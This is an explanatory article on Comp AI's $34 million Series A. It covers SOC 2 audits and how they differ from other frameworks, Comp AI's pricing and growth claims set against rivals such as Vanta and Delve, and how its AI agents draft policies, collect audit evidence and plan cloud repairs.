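# Comp AI's $34 million round and the use of AI agents for security compliance

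## What a SOC 2 audit is and why companies buy software for it

Comp AI, a Miami company that sells AI agents for security compliance, announced a $34 million Series A, an early round of venture capital, in September 2026. Roo Capital and Grand Ventures led the round. An AI agent is a language model that uses browsers, code and other software to carry out a task in several steps. Comp AI's agents prepare software companies for security audits. The main one is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), in which an independent accounting firm reports on how a company protects the data it handles for its customers.

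### Who asks for the report and who writes it

A business that uses online software gives the supplier data it would otherwise keep in-house, such as payroll files or engineering designs. The business usually cannot inspect the supplier's systems, and a supplier with several hundred customers could hardly let each of them do so. A SOC 2 report lets all of them rely on a single examination. *System and Organization Controls*, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), presents the reports as a way for customers to judge the risks of outsourcing.

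No law requires a SOC 2 audit, but companies face commercial pressure to get one. SOC 2 has become a crucial standard for anyone selling online software to large businesses, according to *55% of companies say security risks are at a high* (Garfinkle, 2024). Christina Cacioppo, chief executive of the compliance software company Vanta, told Garfinkle that firms should count compliance as a source of revenue, because each new framework opens a market. Cacioppo has software to sell, but accountants also see this commercial demand. *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2 Report?* (DeKock, 2024) describes many first-time clients who come because a new business opportunity depends on the report.

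The AICPA writes the criteria. The current set is its *2017 Trust Services Criteria*, whose guidance it revised in 2022. It has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accounting firm Baker Tilly defines security as protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage to systems. The company chooses which categories the audit will cover and lists its own controls, the safeguards it relies on to meet the criteria. The auditor then tests the company against that list.

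QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) shows what the finished document looks like. QuesTek is an Illinois company that sells materials-science software, and its report has five parts:

- the auditor's opinion, signed by Insight Assurance, an accounting firm in Tampa;
- an assertion in which QuesTek's management vouches for the description and the controls;
- QuesTek's description of its system, from servers and software to staff and procedures;
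- a table of controls, with the auditor's test of each and the result, which fills about eighty of the report's 110 or so pages;
- management's replies to the failures the auditor found, on which the auditor gives no opinion.

The opinion provides "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, and its scope is limited. Amazon and Microsoft host QuesTek's platform, but Insight Assurance did not examine either company. The report is based on the assumption that they guard their data centres.

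### Type I and Type II

In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls, as designed on a given date, would work if people followed them. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a Type I report on its testing platform as of 1 August 2025. The same Tampa firm signed the report, which lists METR's controls without tests or results. QuesTek's Type II report, which covers 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026, has a column for tests and another for results. DeKock writes that customers who ask for "a SOC 2" generally mean a Type II.

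No rule sets the length of the period, so the company chooses it, usually between three and twelve months, based partly on what its customers will accept. According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the AICPA suggests at least six months, and shorter reports may not give readers meaningful results. Some companies still choose a shorter period. For example, the Type II report of the travel-management firm ATPI (2025) covers only December 2024 to February 2025.

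Some controls may never be used during a three-month audit window. If nobody leaves the company, the auditor has no departure to test. This can happen even in a full year. QuesTek hired no contractors during its twelve months, so Insight Assurance recorded "No testing performed" for the checks on new contractors. DeKock considers a three-month report a reasonable start if annual twelve-month reports follow it. Otherwise, customers may wonder what happened in the other nine months.

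Baker Tilly estimates that the whole process, from the first readiness assessment to a finished report, typically takes nine to fourteen months for a Type II report and three to six months for a Type I. Software can shorten the preparation that makes a company "audit-ready", but not the observation period. Comp AI promises in its announcement to make companies compliant "in days rather than quarters", which for a Type II report can only refer to the preparation.

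### How ISO 27001, HIPAA and GDPR differ

Compliance software usually covers several frameworks at once, and they differ in legal force. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is voluntary like SOC 2. The main difference lies in what the company gets at the end. An accredited auditor can certify a company against ISO 27001, whereas SOC 2, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, ends in an accountant's report and no certificate. (People in the industry, Garfinkle included, call SOC 2 a certification all the same.)

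HIPAA is the American law on health information held by care providers, insurers and the contractors who handle it for them. GDPR is the European Union's law on personal data, and it also applies to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people there. A company covered by either law must comply whether or not a customer asks, and a regulator can penalise it if it fails. Some companies have their accountant examine legal requirements alongside the voluntary SOC 2 criteria, as in Springs Hosting's *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2025). Such a report gives customers some reassurance about legal compliance, but it does not bind the regulator.

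### One control, from policy to report

Most companies that go through SOC 2 have a control that requires them to remove an employee's access when the employee leaves. If the account stays open, the former employee can keep reading customer data, and intruders can use a login that nobody is monitoring.

The relevant criterion, CC6.2, requires a company to remove a user's credentials once it no longer authorises that user's access, but sets no deadline. The 2022 revision added guidance on cutting off remote staff immediately, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, but each company still sets the deadline in its own policy. Security Boulevard (2022) advises picking a period, such as one day, that the company can realistically meet and that will satisfy the auditor. QuesTek chose one business day and METR chose three days, so a login left open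 for two working days would fail QuesTek's control but meet METR's. This is one reason to read the controls in a SOC 2 report as well as the auditor's opinion.

The auditor needs evidence, meaning records that the control exists and works, because a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it. At QuesTek, the evidence for this control is a termination checklist, a ticket for each departure, and the lists of users who still have accounts. The auditor can compare the date a person left with the date their account closed to check whether QuesTek met its one-day deadline.

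Auditors test a control by questioning staff, watching the control in operation, inspecting records, or carrying out the control themselves. They often check only a sample of cases. Insight Assurance inspected the termination tickets for a sample of four former QuesTek employees and found that QuesTek had not removed access for two of them within one business day.

Auditors call such a failure an exception. It appears in the results column next to the control, with the count (two of four, 50%). The entry does not give the number of days the accounts stayed open. The exception appears again under CC6.3, the criterion on changing and removing access rights, because the same control also supports that criterion. QuesTek's management explains at the back of the report that one IT employee had left and the replacement had not yet started, so nobody closed the accounts on time. Management says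 that in future, if the IT employee is away, the personnel department will send the form straight to QuesTek's outside IT contractor.

None of this changed the auditor's opinion. An auditor qualifies an opinion, in effect adding an "except for", when the exceptions are serious enough to keep the company from meeting a criterion. Insight Assurance concluded without qualification that QuesTek's controls had operated effectively in all material respects, even though half of the sampled people who had left the company had kept their access too long and QuesTek had missed its own deadline for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity software vulnerabilities. The auditor gave no reasons for this conclusion in the opinion. A customer who reads only the first few pages of the report will not learn about either failure.

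Exceptions are common. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analysed more than 400 reports that the firm issued in Britain between 2021 and 2023. Only 2% of the Type II reports had no exceptions, compared with 41% of the Type I reports, and about a fifth of all reports carried a qualified opinion. System access accounted for 8% of the controls but 17% of the exceptions, largely because staff acted late or kept no record. The sample mixes SOC 2 with other kinds of assurance report, and 60% of it comes from financial services. The rates for young software companies could well be different, but QuesTek's trouble with departing staff still looks typical.

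KPMG also advises companies that have had an exception of this kind to check every other departure in the period and find out whether anyone used the account after the employee left. In its reply, QuesTek explains the cause and the remedy but doesn't address either of those points, though it reports no significant incidents during the year in its system description.

### What the first platforms automated

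Before compliance software existed, companies sent their auditors screenshots, PDFs and other documents that soon went out of date. Vanta, founded in 2018, set out to replace that process, and Drata is a competitor. Both sell compliance platforms, which organise a customer's policies, controls and evidence in one place. A platform uses integrations to read data from the customer's other systems, such as its cloud account, code repository and staff directory. It compares the settings in those systems with the customer's list of controls, files the results as evidence and flags any failures.

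One record can often serve several frameworks, and Vanta automates evidence collection for more than 35 of them, according to its AWS marketplace listing. The market is large, with Gartner putting Vanta's customers at more than 15,000 companies in March 2026. METR used Vanta, while QuesTek used Drata. Insight Assurance did part of QuesTek's audit inside Drata, where it checked, for example, that staff could open the company's policies and that QuesTek kept a directory of its suppliers.

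These platforms mostly automated the collection of evidence, while people often still had to carry out the controls. Software can show that a former employee's account is still open, but usually a person has to close it, and at QuesTek that person's post was vacant. According to the same report, one of QuesTek's controls is that it monitors its security continuously with Drata and deals with problems promptly. Insight Assurance inspected the platform and noted no exceptions, although QuesTek was late to fix, or never fixed, 98% of its high-severity vulnerabilities that year.

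KPMG's figures suggest that much of this work remains. Automated controls rose from 12% of the total in 2021 to only 15% in 2023, and manual controls accounted for 89% of the exceptions. About a third of the controls in the reports on technology companies concerned policies and procedures, which people have to write, approve and follow. KPMG's separate planning list for companies preparing for SOC 2 includes deciding which systems the report will cover, assessing risks in depth, surveying senior executives, planning for incidents and training staff. A platform can supply templates and reminders for most of these tasks, but somebody who knows the business still has to do the thinking, or at least did when these products first came out.

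Estimates of the hours compliance takes come mainly from vendors. In a survey that Vanta (2025) commissioned, business and IT leaders said their organisations spend 12 working weeks a year on compliance tasks, up from 11 the year before. They spent another nine weeks reviewing the security of their suppliers, which SOC 2 reports are supposed to make easier. Some 61% said they spent more time proving their security than improving it. According to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, which drew on Vanta's earlier survey, automation could save up to five weeks a year, which would still leave more than half of the 11 weeks reported in that survey.

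Only rough price figures are available. The product directory *Vanta Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* found no published price for Vanta in November 2026, and listed a starting price of $7,500 a year for Secureframe, a competitor. The auditor's fee is extra, and the anonymous comparison site soc2auditors gives a range of $12,000 to $100,000 for a Type II report. At the lowest of these prices, a small company would pay around $20,000 in its first year for the software and audit, not counting its employees' time.

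Comp AI aims to reduce that time. In its announcement, the company credits the first generation of compliance software with replacing spreadsheets, consultants and months of manual preparation, but argues that people still do much of the underlying work. The older companies are competing for the same business. Vanta's marketplace listing now includes an agent that manages tasks, recommends next steps and drafts audit documents.

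## The $34 million round and the company behind it

Comp AI announced the round on 17 September 2026, less than twenty months after it released its first product. It plans to expand from audit preparation into what it calls continuous cybersecurity, which means watching customers' systems in real time and testing their applications and infrastructure for weaknesses. It also wants larger customers. Comp AI intends to hire in product, engineering, operations, sales, customer success and marketing, at its Miami headquarters and its New York office. It does not say how many people it will hire or how it will divide the money.

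### What the founders and investors expect

The founders argue that a yearly audit goes out of date quickly. Lewis Carhart, the chief executive, gave TechCrunch the example of a company that completes its SOC 2 audit and, two weeks later, starts using an AI agent that can access customer data or change permissions. *Comp AI raises $34m to turn compliance into continuous monitoring* (Dina, 2026) reports Carhart as saying that the audit is still valid but was never meant to show later changes as they happen. Claudio Fuentes, the chief operating officer, says compliance work could only be done from time to time because people had to do most of it by hand.

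Varun Sridhar, a principal at Roo Capital, agrees that businesses can no longer treat compliance as a yearly exercise. He cites strong customer demand but gives no figures. Roo Capital also offers help with recruitment and growth.

A growing number of Grand Ventures' portfolio companies have left other compliance platforms for Comp AI, and Nathan Owen, a general partner at the firm, says all of them praised it. Those companies have used the product, but they share an investor with Comp AI, so they are not a neutral sample.

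Grand Ventures had also co-led the previous round. At that time, Owen described the firm in *Why We Invested in Comp AI* as investing at the pre-seed and seed stages, before a Series A. Its decision to co-lead a later round may reflect what it learned from a year as an investor, but existing shareholders also gain on paper when a new round raises the share price. Roo Capital's investment is probably better evidence of outside confidence, since Comp AI did not name Roo among its earlier investors.

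### From free software to a $37.5 million company

The company's press releases give different founding dates. According to CyberNewsWire's *Bubba AI, Inc. is launching Comp AI to help 100,000 startups* (2025), Carhart founded the parent company, Bubba AI, in late 2024, while the Series A announcement gives January 2025. The later date matches the product's launch on 29 January 2025.

Comp AI launched as a free, open-source alternative to Vanta and Drata, so anyone could read, change and run its code. The first version had an AI policy editor, a risk register, automated scans of Amazon and Google cloud accounts, and tools for tracking staff training and suppliers. EINPresswire's *Comp AI Launches Open Source Competitor to Vanta and Drata* (2025) also set out the company's aim of helping 100,000 companies achieve compliance by 2032. In April 2025 the founders presented the product on Product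 Hunt, a site where users vote on new software, and it came first that day. The launch text on hunted.space, which tracks such launches, gives 2030 as the target date, but the company's press releases before and after it give 2032.

To grow from a thousand customers to its goal of 100,000 by the end of 2032, Comp AI would have to slightly more than double its customers every year for six years. Companies that use the free software might also count towards the goal, since the founders spoke of helping companies rather than selling to them. The Series A announcement does not mention the goal.

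Carhart started the company with Claudio Fuentes and Mariano Fuentes, who is now its chief technology officer. Owen writes that the three met at Leap AI, where they built software for automating work with AI. The company appealed to Owen because Vanta and Drata seemed designed for customers with time, money and somebody who understood auditors. Before investing, Owen's firm spoke to solo founders and two-person teams who had used Comp AI to achieve SOC 2 without a compliance specialist. The firm had not seen this before among its thirty-odd portfolio companies.

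Comp AI announced on 1 August 2025 that it had raised $2.6 million in a pre-seed round, usually the first outside money a start-up raises. Grand Ventures led the round with OSS Capital, which specializes in open-source companies. The individual investors included David Cramer, founder of the software company Sentry, and Ben Tossell of Ben's Bites. CyberNewsWire's *Comp AI Raises $2.6M in Pre-Seed Funding to Revolutionize Enterprise Compliance* (2025) describes Comp AI as a San Francisco company that had come out of stealth in April, although it had by then issued at least two press releases.

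The emphasis had changed by September 2026, when the Series A announcement presented Comp AI as a maker of AI agents and never used the words "open source". The announcement also doesn't mention OSS Capital, so it is unclear whether that firm invested again.

The two rounds add up to $36.6 million, but Dina, citing TechCrunch, puts the total at $37.5 million. The $0.9 million gap is unexplained. Rounding could account for at most about $0.6 million of it, and Comp AI may also have taken small investments between rounds without announcing them, as start-ups sometimes do.

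### How Comp AI makes money

Comp AI still offers a free platform, along with a managed service in which its staff run the compliance process for the customer, according to G2's *Comp AI Pricing Overview*. The code is licensed under AGPLv3, and the project calls its business model "Open Core", according to Help Net Security's *Comp AI*. Open-core companies usually keep some features under a commercial licence, so the label seems inconsistent with the claim in Comp AI's *How much does SOC 2 cost?* that the product is fully open source.

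Customers of the managed service get the platform, help from compliance specialists over Slack, an audit by an outside accounting firm, and a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Comp AI says Vanta's customers pay for the audit and the test separately.

Comp AI's *Compliance That Helps You Close Deals*, an undated advertisement, prices the whole package at $5,000 to $10,000 but also gives a starting price of $3,000. The company's pricing page, *Pricing tailored to your compliance scope*, no longer lists prices. Buyers get a quote on a 20-minute call, based on the frameworks they need, their company's size, their deadline, and whether they want the audit and penetration test.

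Comp AI's advertising does not always match this. *SOC 2 for a fixed fee. Platform, auditor, pentest included* promises no charges that rise with headcount, but headcount helps set the quote. *Real audits, real pentest. One fixed fee* promises "no demo-gated quotes" but later says buyers will get their exact quote in the demo.

The package is very cheap for what it contains. In its fixed-fee advertisement, Comp AI estimates what a customer would pay for each part separately:

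- $10,000 to $25,000 for a compliance platform such as Vanta or Drata;
- $12,000 to $25,000 for the audit;
- $10,000 to $20,000 for the penetration test.

It also says that most of its customers pay less in total than the audit alone would cost. These estimates are sales material, and they vary. The company's cost guide puts Vanta's software at $22,000 to $80,000 a year, roughly two to three times its other estimate. But the low end of its audit estimate matches the $12,000 that soc2auditors gives for a Type II report.

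If that is the going rate, a $10,000 package would not even cover the auditor. Comp AI could be paying auditors much less than usual because it sends them many small, similar clients. It could also be doing the penetration tests cheaply with software, or using investors' money to sell below cost. It has not published what it pays auditors, so outsiders can't tell which. Low audit fees would matter to the people who read the reports as well as to investors, because an auditor who earns little from each client has less time for each one.

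The money-back guarantee also takes two forms. Comp AI's *SOC 2 Audit-Ready in Hours, Not Months. Guaranteed or It's Free*, published when the company claimed more than 600 customers, offers a refund to anyone who does not pass the audit and claims that every customer so far had passed on the first attempt. The fixed-fee advertisement, which claims more than 1,000 customers, offers a refund if Comp AI does not get the customer ready for the audit within 14 days, and explicitly excludes the auditor's opinion. The customer counts suggest that this narrower guarantee is newer. It is also easier to reconcile with an independent audit, because Comp AI no longer loses money when the auditor's opinion is unfavorable.

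### What the growth figures show

Comp AI claims more than 1,000 customers and a 15-fold rise in annual recurring revenue (ARR) over the past year. ARR is the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. No accounting standard defines it, so companies have some freedom in what they count.

The customer figure is plausible. Other undated pages on Comp AI's website give figures of more than 600, more than 700 and, in a comparison with Secureframe, more than 830, as one would expect from a growing company that updates its website unevenly. But Comp AI does not define "customer". The figure could include companies that pay for the full service, those on a trial, and perhaps some that use only the free software. Such numbers can differ widely depending on who is counted. The August 2025 press release reported that more than 3,500 companies had joined a testing programme before the launch.

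The announcement gives a second growth figure, that the company "has grown 10x year-over-year", without specifying what grew. The figure appears in a sentence about hiring, so it may refer to staff. If it refers to customers, it would be consistent with the 15-fold rise in revenue if the average customer paid one and a half times as much as a year earlier. It can't refer to ARR unless one of the two figures is wrong or they cover different periods.

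Comp AI has not disclosed its valuation, its ARR in dollars, or its retention, meaning how many customers stay and how much they keep spending. Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Comp AI raises USD $34 million in Series A funding* that the company also gave no breakdown of contract sizes. Its advertised prices allow a rough illustration of ARR. If Comp AI had exactly 1,000 customers, all paying the same amount each year, its ARR today would be 1,000 times that amount, and its ARR a year earlier would be one-fifteenth of today's.

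| Assumed yearly price | ARR in September 2026 | ARR a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3 million | $200,000 |
| $5,000 | $5 million | $330,000 |
| $10,000 | $10 million | $670,000 |

The figures in the table are not estimates of the company's actual revenue, because customers with several frameworks or hundreds of employees presumably pay more than $10,000, and customers on the free software pay nothing. They do show that the growth probably started from a small base. If the average price stayed the same, a 15-fold rise to 1,000 customers means that Comp AI had about 67 customers in September 2025, eight months after it launched.

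The only outside revenue figure is $1.1 million for November 2025, from GetLatka's *How Comp AI CEO Claudio Fuentes grew Comp AI to $1.1M revenue*. This fits the last row of the table, because steady growth from $670,000 in September would have produced about $1.05 million by November. The match may be luck, since GetLatka also lists Comp AI as having raised no outside money, three months after the pre-seed announcement, and names the wrong founder as chief executive.

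Growth has slowed, if the company's earlier claim was accurate. In August 2025 it reported monthly growth of more than 89%, again without saying what it was measuring. At that rate, a business would grow about 2,000-fold in a year. A 15-fold rise works out at 25% a month, which is still very fast. Few companies keep growing as fast as they did in their first months, so the slowdown is not surprising, but it is a reason not to expect another 15-fold rise.

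It is also unclear how much of the revenue recurs. Comp AI's *Compliance that helps you close deals*, a near-copy of the earlier advertisement comparing the company with its rival Thoropass, offers monthly pricing with no annual commitment but does not specify what period the $3,000 starting price covers. A start-up that needs one report to win a contract could pay for a few months and leave, though demand for a new Type II report every year gives it a reason to stay. If Comp AI calculates ARR by multiplying such a customer's monthly payment by twelve, the figure will overstate what the company collects.

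Because Comp AI sells a bundle, part of each fee goes to the accounting firm, and part may also go to a penetration tester. A dollar of Comp AI's ARR could therefore be worth less to it than a dollar of ARR is to a company that sells only software. The difference depends on the auditors' fees and on how many compliance specialists Comp AI needs to answer its customers on Slack.

### How the round compares with its rivals'

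Comp AI's closest match is Delve, another young company that sells AI agents for compliance. Delve raised $32 million in July 2025, when it had more than 500 customers, according to Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025). Including $3.3 million raised in 2024, its total was $35.3 million, slightly less than Comp AI's. Zania, a Palo Alto company whose AI agents handle risk and compliance work, raised a smaller Series A of $18 million, led by NEA, a large venture capital firm. That round brought Zania's total to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Zania Raises $18 Million for AI-Powered GRC Platform*.

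Delve's round valued it at $300 million, according to RegTech Analyst's *Delve raises $32m to automate compliance with AI*, so its new investors bought about 11% of the company. If Comp AI sold the same share, its valuation would be around $320 million, or 32 to 107 times the ARR in the table above. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's valuation in 2025 at about 19 times its ARR and Drata's in December 2022 at about 66 times. Comp AI's investors may have paid a high price for fast growth, or received a larger share than Delve's did. Comp AI's ARR may also be well above $10 million.

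Investors had reason to be careful by the time Comp AI raised its money. In March 2026, Delve was accused of using cooperative audit firms to produce hundreds of nearly identical SOC 2 reports. Sacra expects the affair to help established companies such as Vanta and make buyers warier of cheap, fast compliance. Comp AI advertises low prices and speed, but it still raised more than Delve had. It now advertises the contrast with Delve, promising Delve's customers an independent auditor of their choice and evidence they can check.

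Vanta is far larger than any of these companies. Lazarus (2026) reports in *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America* that it passed $300 million in ARR in April 2026, three times its ARR two years earlier, and had more than 16,000 customers, about 1,000 employees and a valuation of $4.15 billion from July 2025. It has raised more than $500 million since 2018. By November it had more than 20,000 customers, according to Fairfield (2026) in *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’*. In a little over six months, Vanta added about four times as many customers as Comp AI has in total.

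Drata is the other established rival. Sacra estimates that its ARR was $98 million in January 2025. Its last known valuation was $2 billion, in December 2022.

Vanta's figures work out at nearly $19,000 of ARR per customer. That is roughly two to four times the $5,000 to $10,000 that Comp AI has advertised, which includes the audit. The gap leaves Comp AI room to undercut Vanta among small start-ups. It also helps explain why Comp AI wants larger customers and something to sell them besides audit preparation. Vanta is also expanding beyond audit preparation. On 9 November 2026 it announced that it had bought Pillar Security, whose software tests AI agents for weaknesses and protects them while they run.

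## How Comp AI's agents prepare a company for an audit

Comp AI can charge so little partly by having software do work that consultants and customers' employees used to do. Its AI agents share that work with ordinary programs, Comp AI's compliance specialists and the customer. The division of work matters because ordinary programs and language models fail in different ways. An ordinary program applies the same rule every time, even when the rule is wrong, while a language model can handle a situation nobody planned for but may misread it or write something untrue.

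Comp AI publishes most of its code and its technical documentation, so outsiders can see much of how the product works. CodeDocs Vault's *AI & LLM Integration* is an unsigned set of notes on the code. The notes appear to be machine-written, so they are a weaker source than the code itself, and the models they name have probably changed since.

### Onboarding

A new customer describes its business, including its headcount, its software and where it stores its data, and connects its cloud, personnel and engineering systems. In a proposal for prospective customers, Comp AI allots ten minutes to this automated phase, which produces policies, a list of risks and supplier assessments. The customer also gets a trust portal, a public web page about its security. Comp AI suggests using the portal to tell buyers "SOC 2 in progress" on the first day, before an auditor has reviewed anything.

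Comp AI's specialists do much of the next phase. They go through the plan with the customer, set up the evidence collection and ask for whatever is missing. The proposal allows less than five hours for this. In an older advertisement, *Get SOC 2 compliant in 14 days. Guaranteed*, the company claimed that its agents do 95% of the work. It did not explain how it measured that, and the proposal leaves a good deal of the work to Comp AI's staff.

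Mistakes made during onboarding carry over into later steps, which reuse the answers. If a founder forgets a second cloud account, or a contractor who can read customer data, the policies and the risk list will probably leave them out too. The software can only check systems that somebody has connected, but a specialist may catch the gap by asking the right question on the call.

### Policies and the risk list

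Comp AI advertises 30 policies "drafted in minutes". Its code seems to use templates, although the company says it doesn't. According to CodeDocs Vault's *AI & LLM Architecture*, which apparently describes an earlier version, each policy starts as a template with gaps for details such as the company's name, industry, headcount, devices and hosting. The template also has passages that apply only to SOC 2 or only to HIPAA. A language model fills the gaps from the onboarding answers and removes the passages for frameworks the customer hasn't chosen. The later notes still list a template among the inputs, and name GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as the drafter.

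Templates are a sensible way to do this because an expert can check a template once, whereas a model writing from scratch could leave out a topic the auditor expects. But two similar start-ups will probably end up with similar policies, despite the claim in Comp AI's *SOC 2 compliance without the enterprise price tag* that no two customers get the same boilerplate.

The customer then has to review and approve the drafts, a step Comp AI schedules for the first two weeks. To edit a policy later, the user types a request, and the policy editor shows what it would add and delete. The editor changes nothing until the user confirms, according to Help Net Security.

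The main danger is that a company adopts a policy requiring a safeguard it doesn't have. Suppose the draft requires the company to close a departing employee's accounts within one business day. The founder approves it because it sounds reasonable, but nobody has the job of closing accounts, so the company will miss the deadline. A Type I auditor might accept the control, but a Type II auditor who samples departures will record an exception, as QuesTek's auditor did.

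Careful review would catch this, but reading 30 policies at ten minutes each takes five hours, which is all the time Comp AI says a customer's team needs to spend. A customer who stays within that limit has either skimmed the policies or relied on Comp AI's staff to read them. CodeDocs Vault also reports that the code removes "to review" markers from the drafts before saving them. If those markers show where a person should check a detail, removing them makes the review harder.

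The risk list needs the same attention. A model can easily suggest phishing, stolen laptops and an outage at the cloud provider from the onboarding answers. But the list won't show that only one engineer can restore the database unless somebody provides that information. A person also has to decide which risks the company will accept and which it will pay to reduce, because that depends on how much loss the owners can bear.

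### Five ways of gathering evidence

Comp AI collects evidence in several ways, and only two of them use a language model.

| Method | Who or what does the work | What the auditor sees | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in check | Fixed code reading an integration | Values from the customer's system | The code reads incomplete data |
| Device agent | A fixed program on each computer | The state of four security settings | Somebody never installed it |
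| Generated check | Code written by a language model | The result of each scheduled run | The code answers a slightly different question |
| Browser agent | A language model operating a browser | A screenshot | The model opens the wrong page or misreads it |
| Manual upload | An employee | A document or image | The file is old or incomplete |

According to Comp AI's *Integrations*, built-in checks start once the customer has connected a system and filled in any settings the checks need, and they run again every day. Each check can be linked to a task on the customer's list, and the platform marks the task as done when the check passes. In the documentation's example, the task "Code Changes" is linked to a check on GitHub, where many companies keep their code. The check looks for "branch protection", a setting that can stop developers from changing the main copy of the code without a colleague's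 approval. A pass is good evidence about the setting, but it can't show whether colleagues read the changes they approve.

The device agent is an ordinary program rather than an AI agent. It checks disk encryption, antivirus software, password rules and the screen lock every hour, according to Help Net Security. Comp AI advertises that the program flags failures "instantly", but hourly checks can take up to an hour to detect one. That delay is unlikely to matter to an auditor.

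If the built-in checks do not cover something, the customer can ask an agent to write a new one. Comp AI's *Automated Evidence* uses the example of Dependabot, a GitHub tool that warns developers about vulnerable software components. The user types a request to check whether Dependabot is enabled and return the results. The agent builds an automation and asks for any access keys it needs. The user then tests it and, if satisfied with the output, publishes the automation, which then runs on a schedule.

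The person who clicks "Publish" has to know what the auditor will want. In the documentation's example, the user asks whether Dependabot is on, but the automation returns Dependabot's alerts. Depending on how the agent wrote the automation, an empty list could mean that the code has no known vulnerabilities or that Dependabot is off. The example also covers only one repository, and a company may have dozens. Once published, a faulty check will produce the same misleading evidence every time it runs.

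The browser agent checks settings that are easier to see on a web page than to read through an integration. Comp AI (2026) gives the example of telling the agent to open a GitHub repository, click through to its rules and verify that a particular rule exists. CodeDocs Vault reports that the agent uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to interpret the page, takes at most 20 steps and saves screenshots of what it finds. The agent can fail if the login expires, the website's layout changes or the model goes to the wrong repository.

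A screenshot is also weaker evidence than data from an integration. An integration returns values, such as a user's name and whether two-factor login is on, that another program can count or fetch again. A screenshot shows only what was on the screen. Comp AI's advertising promises "no screenshots" on one page and "every screenshot" on another. A daily screenshot from an agent is still more useful than one an employee takes the week before the audit, provided somebody looks at it.

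Some evidence will always come from employees, such as meeting minutes or notes from an emergency drill. Comp AI timestamps each upload and concedes that manual evidence is "not ideal". The timestamp shows when the file was uploaded, which may be long after somebody wrote it.

Comp AI's integration counts are hard to interpret because they vary widely and the company doesn't explain why. It reported 549 in April 2026. Its page comparing itself with Drata lists more than 580 integrations but also 11 "native" ones, along with a custom agent for other systems. The technical documentation lists eight built-in integrations, and CodeDocs Vault counts more than 30 connectors in the code. The larger figures may include connections that do very little. The documentation describes the link to Rippling, a personnel system, as importing the list of employees, while the AWS link covers about 50 of Amazon's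 cloud services. Buyers would learn more by asking what Comp AI checks in the five or six systems they use.

### An example: multi-factor login on a cloud account

Suppose a company has a control requiring everyone who can sign in to its AWS account to use multi-factor login, which means a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. With a built-in check, the company would produce the evidence for this control as follows.

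1. An administrator runs a script in AWS. The script creates a role called CompAI-Auditor, which lets Comp AI read the account's settings but not change them.
2. The administrator pastes the role's identifier into Comp AI and chooses which regions to scan. According to Comp AI's *AWS Cloud Tests*, AWS issues short-lived credentials for each scan, so Comp AI never stores a permanent key.
3. The scan reads IAM, the AWS service that controls who can log in and what they can do. For the root account, which has unrestricted access, a check needs only one value. The independent security site RTAPulse explains that AWS reports 1 if multi-factor login is on and 0 if it is off.
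4. For everyone else, a check has to go through the list of users. Comp AI shows developers how to do this for an imaginary service in Comp AI's *Writing Integrations*. The sample code fetches the users, records a failure for each one without two-factor login, and records a pass only if it finds none.
5. If 39 of the company's 40 users have it, the check fails and names the remaining user. Once that person turns it on, the next run records that all 40 users have it, and the platform can mark the task as done.

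None of these steps uses a language model. The result is repeatable, and an auditor who doubts it can ask for a rerun of the check or look at the user list in AWS.

The sample code would also report a pass in two cases where it shouldn't. If the service returned an empty list, perhaps because of a fault, the code would find no users without two-factor login and report that "All 0 users" have it. Many services also send long lists one page at a time, and the sample reads only the first page. If a page held 100 users, a company with 140 could pass without a check on the last 40. Comp AI warns developers about long lists in the same guide and provides a function that fetches every page. The sample is a teaching aid, so the real AWS check may well have neither fault, but customers who see a green tick will rarely read the code to find out.

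The evidence also doesn't fully prove the control, which requires the company to enforce multi-factor login. It shows only that every user has turned it on. A user created just after the daily check could log in with only a password until the next one. To prove enforcement, the check would have to read the rule that refuses access without a second proof of identity. An auditor might accept the weaker evidence for a company with 40 users, but should know whether it shows use or enforcement.

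Some companies have their staff sign in to AWS through Google or another central login. Those employees may have no separate AWS user, so the evidence has to come from the central system. Comp AI has a two-factor check for Google Workspace. A company with several AWS accounts must connect each of them, which the platform allows, according to Comp AI's *Cloud Tests*.

The browser agent could produce evidence for the same control by opening the list of users in AWS and taking a screenshot. The auditor would see the account's name and a familiar page, but only the users who fit on the screen, so an integration is the better choice here.

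When the check fails, the employee has to fix the problem, because the second proof usually depends on their own phone. Comp AI can repair some other faults, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open, if the customer creates a second role with permission to make changes. According to CodeDocs Vault, Anthropic's Claude Opus plans the repair, then revises the plan after the software reads the current settings. Once the user acknowledges the plan, the software carries it out and keeps steps for undoing it.

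The developers set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. The model can still give the same wrong answer every time, although CodeDocs Vault presents this setting as a safety measure. A bad change to permissions could take the customer's product offline, so whoever approves the plan needs to understand its commands.

### Supplier assessments and text for the auditor

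A company going through SOC 2 also has to consider the risks from its suppliers. Comp AI's software takes a supplier's web address, copies the site's main pages and searches for news of security incidents. A language model then writes an assessment, rates the risks low, medium or high, notes any certifications it finds and creates follow-up tasks. CodeDocs Vault names GPT-5.2 as the model in the later version.

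This is a reasonable first pass for a start-up with 60 suppliers and no security staff. But the website is the supplier's own marketing, and a SOC 2 badge there doesn't show what the report behind it contains. Someone at the customer company should request the reports of the few suppliers that hold sensitive data, read the exceptions and decide whether to keep using those suppliers.

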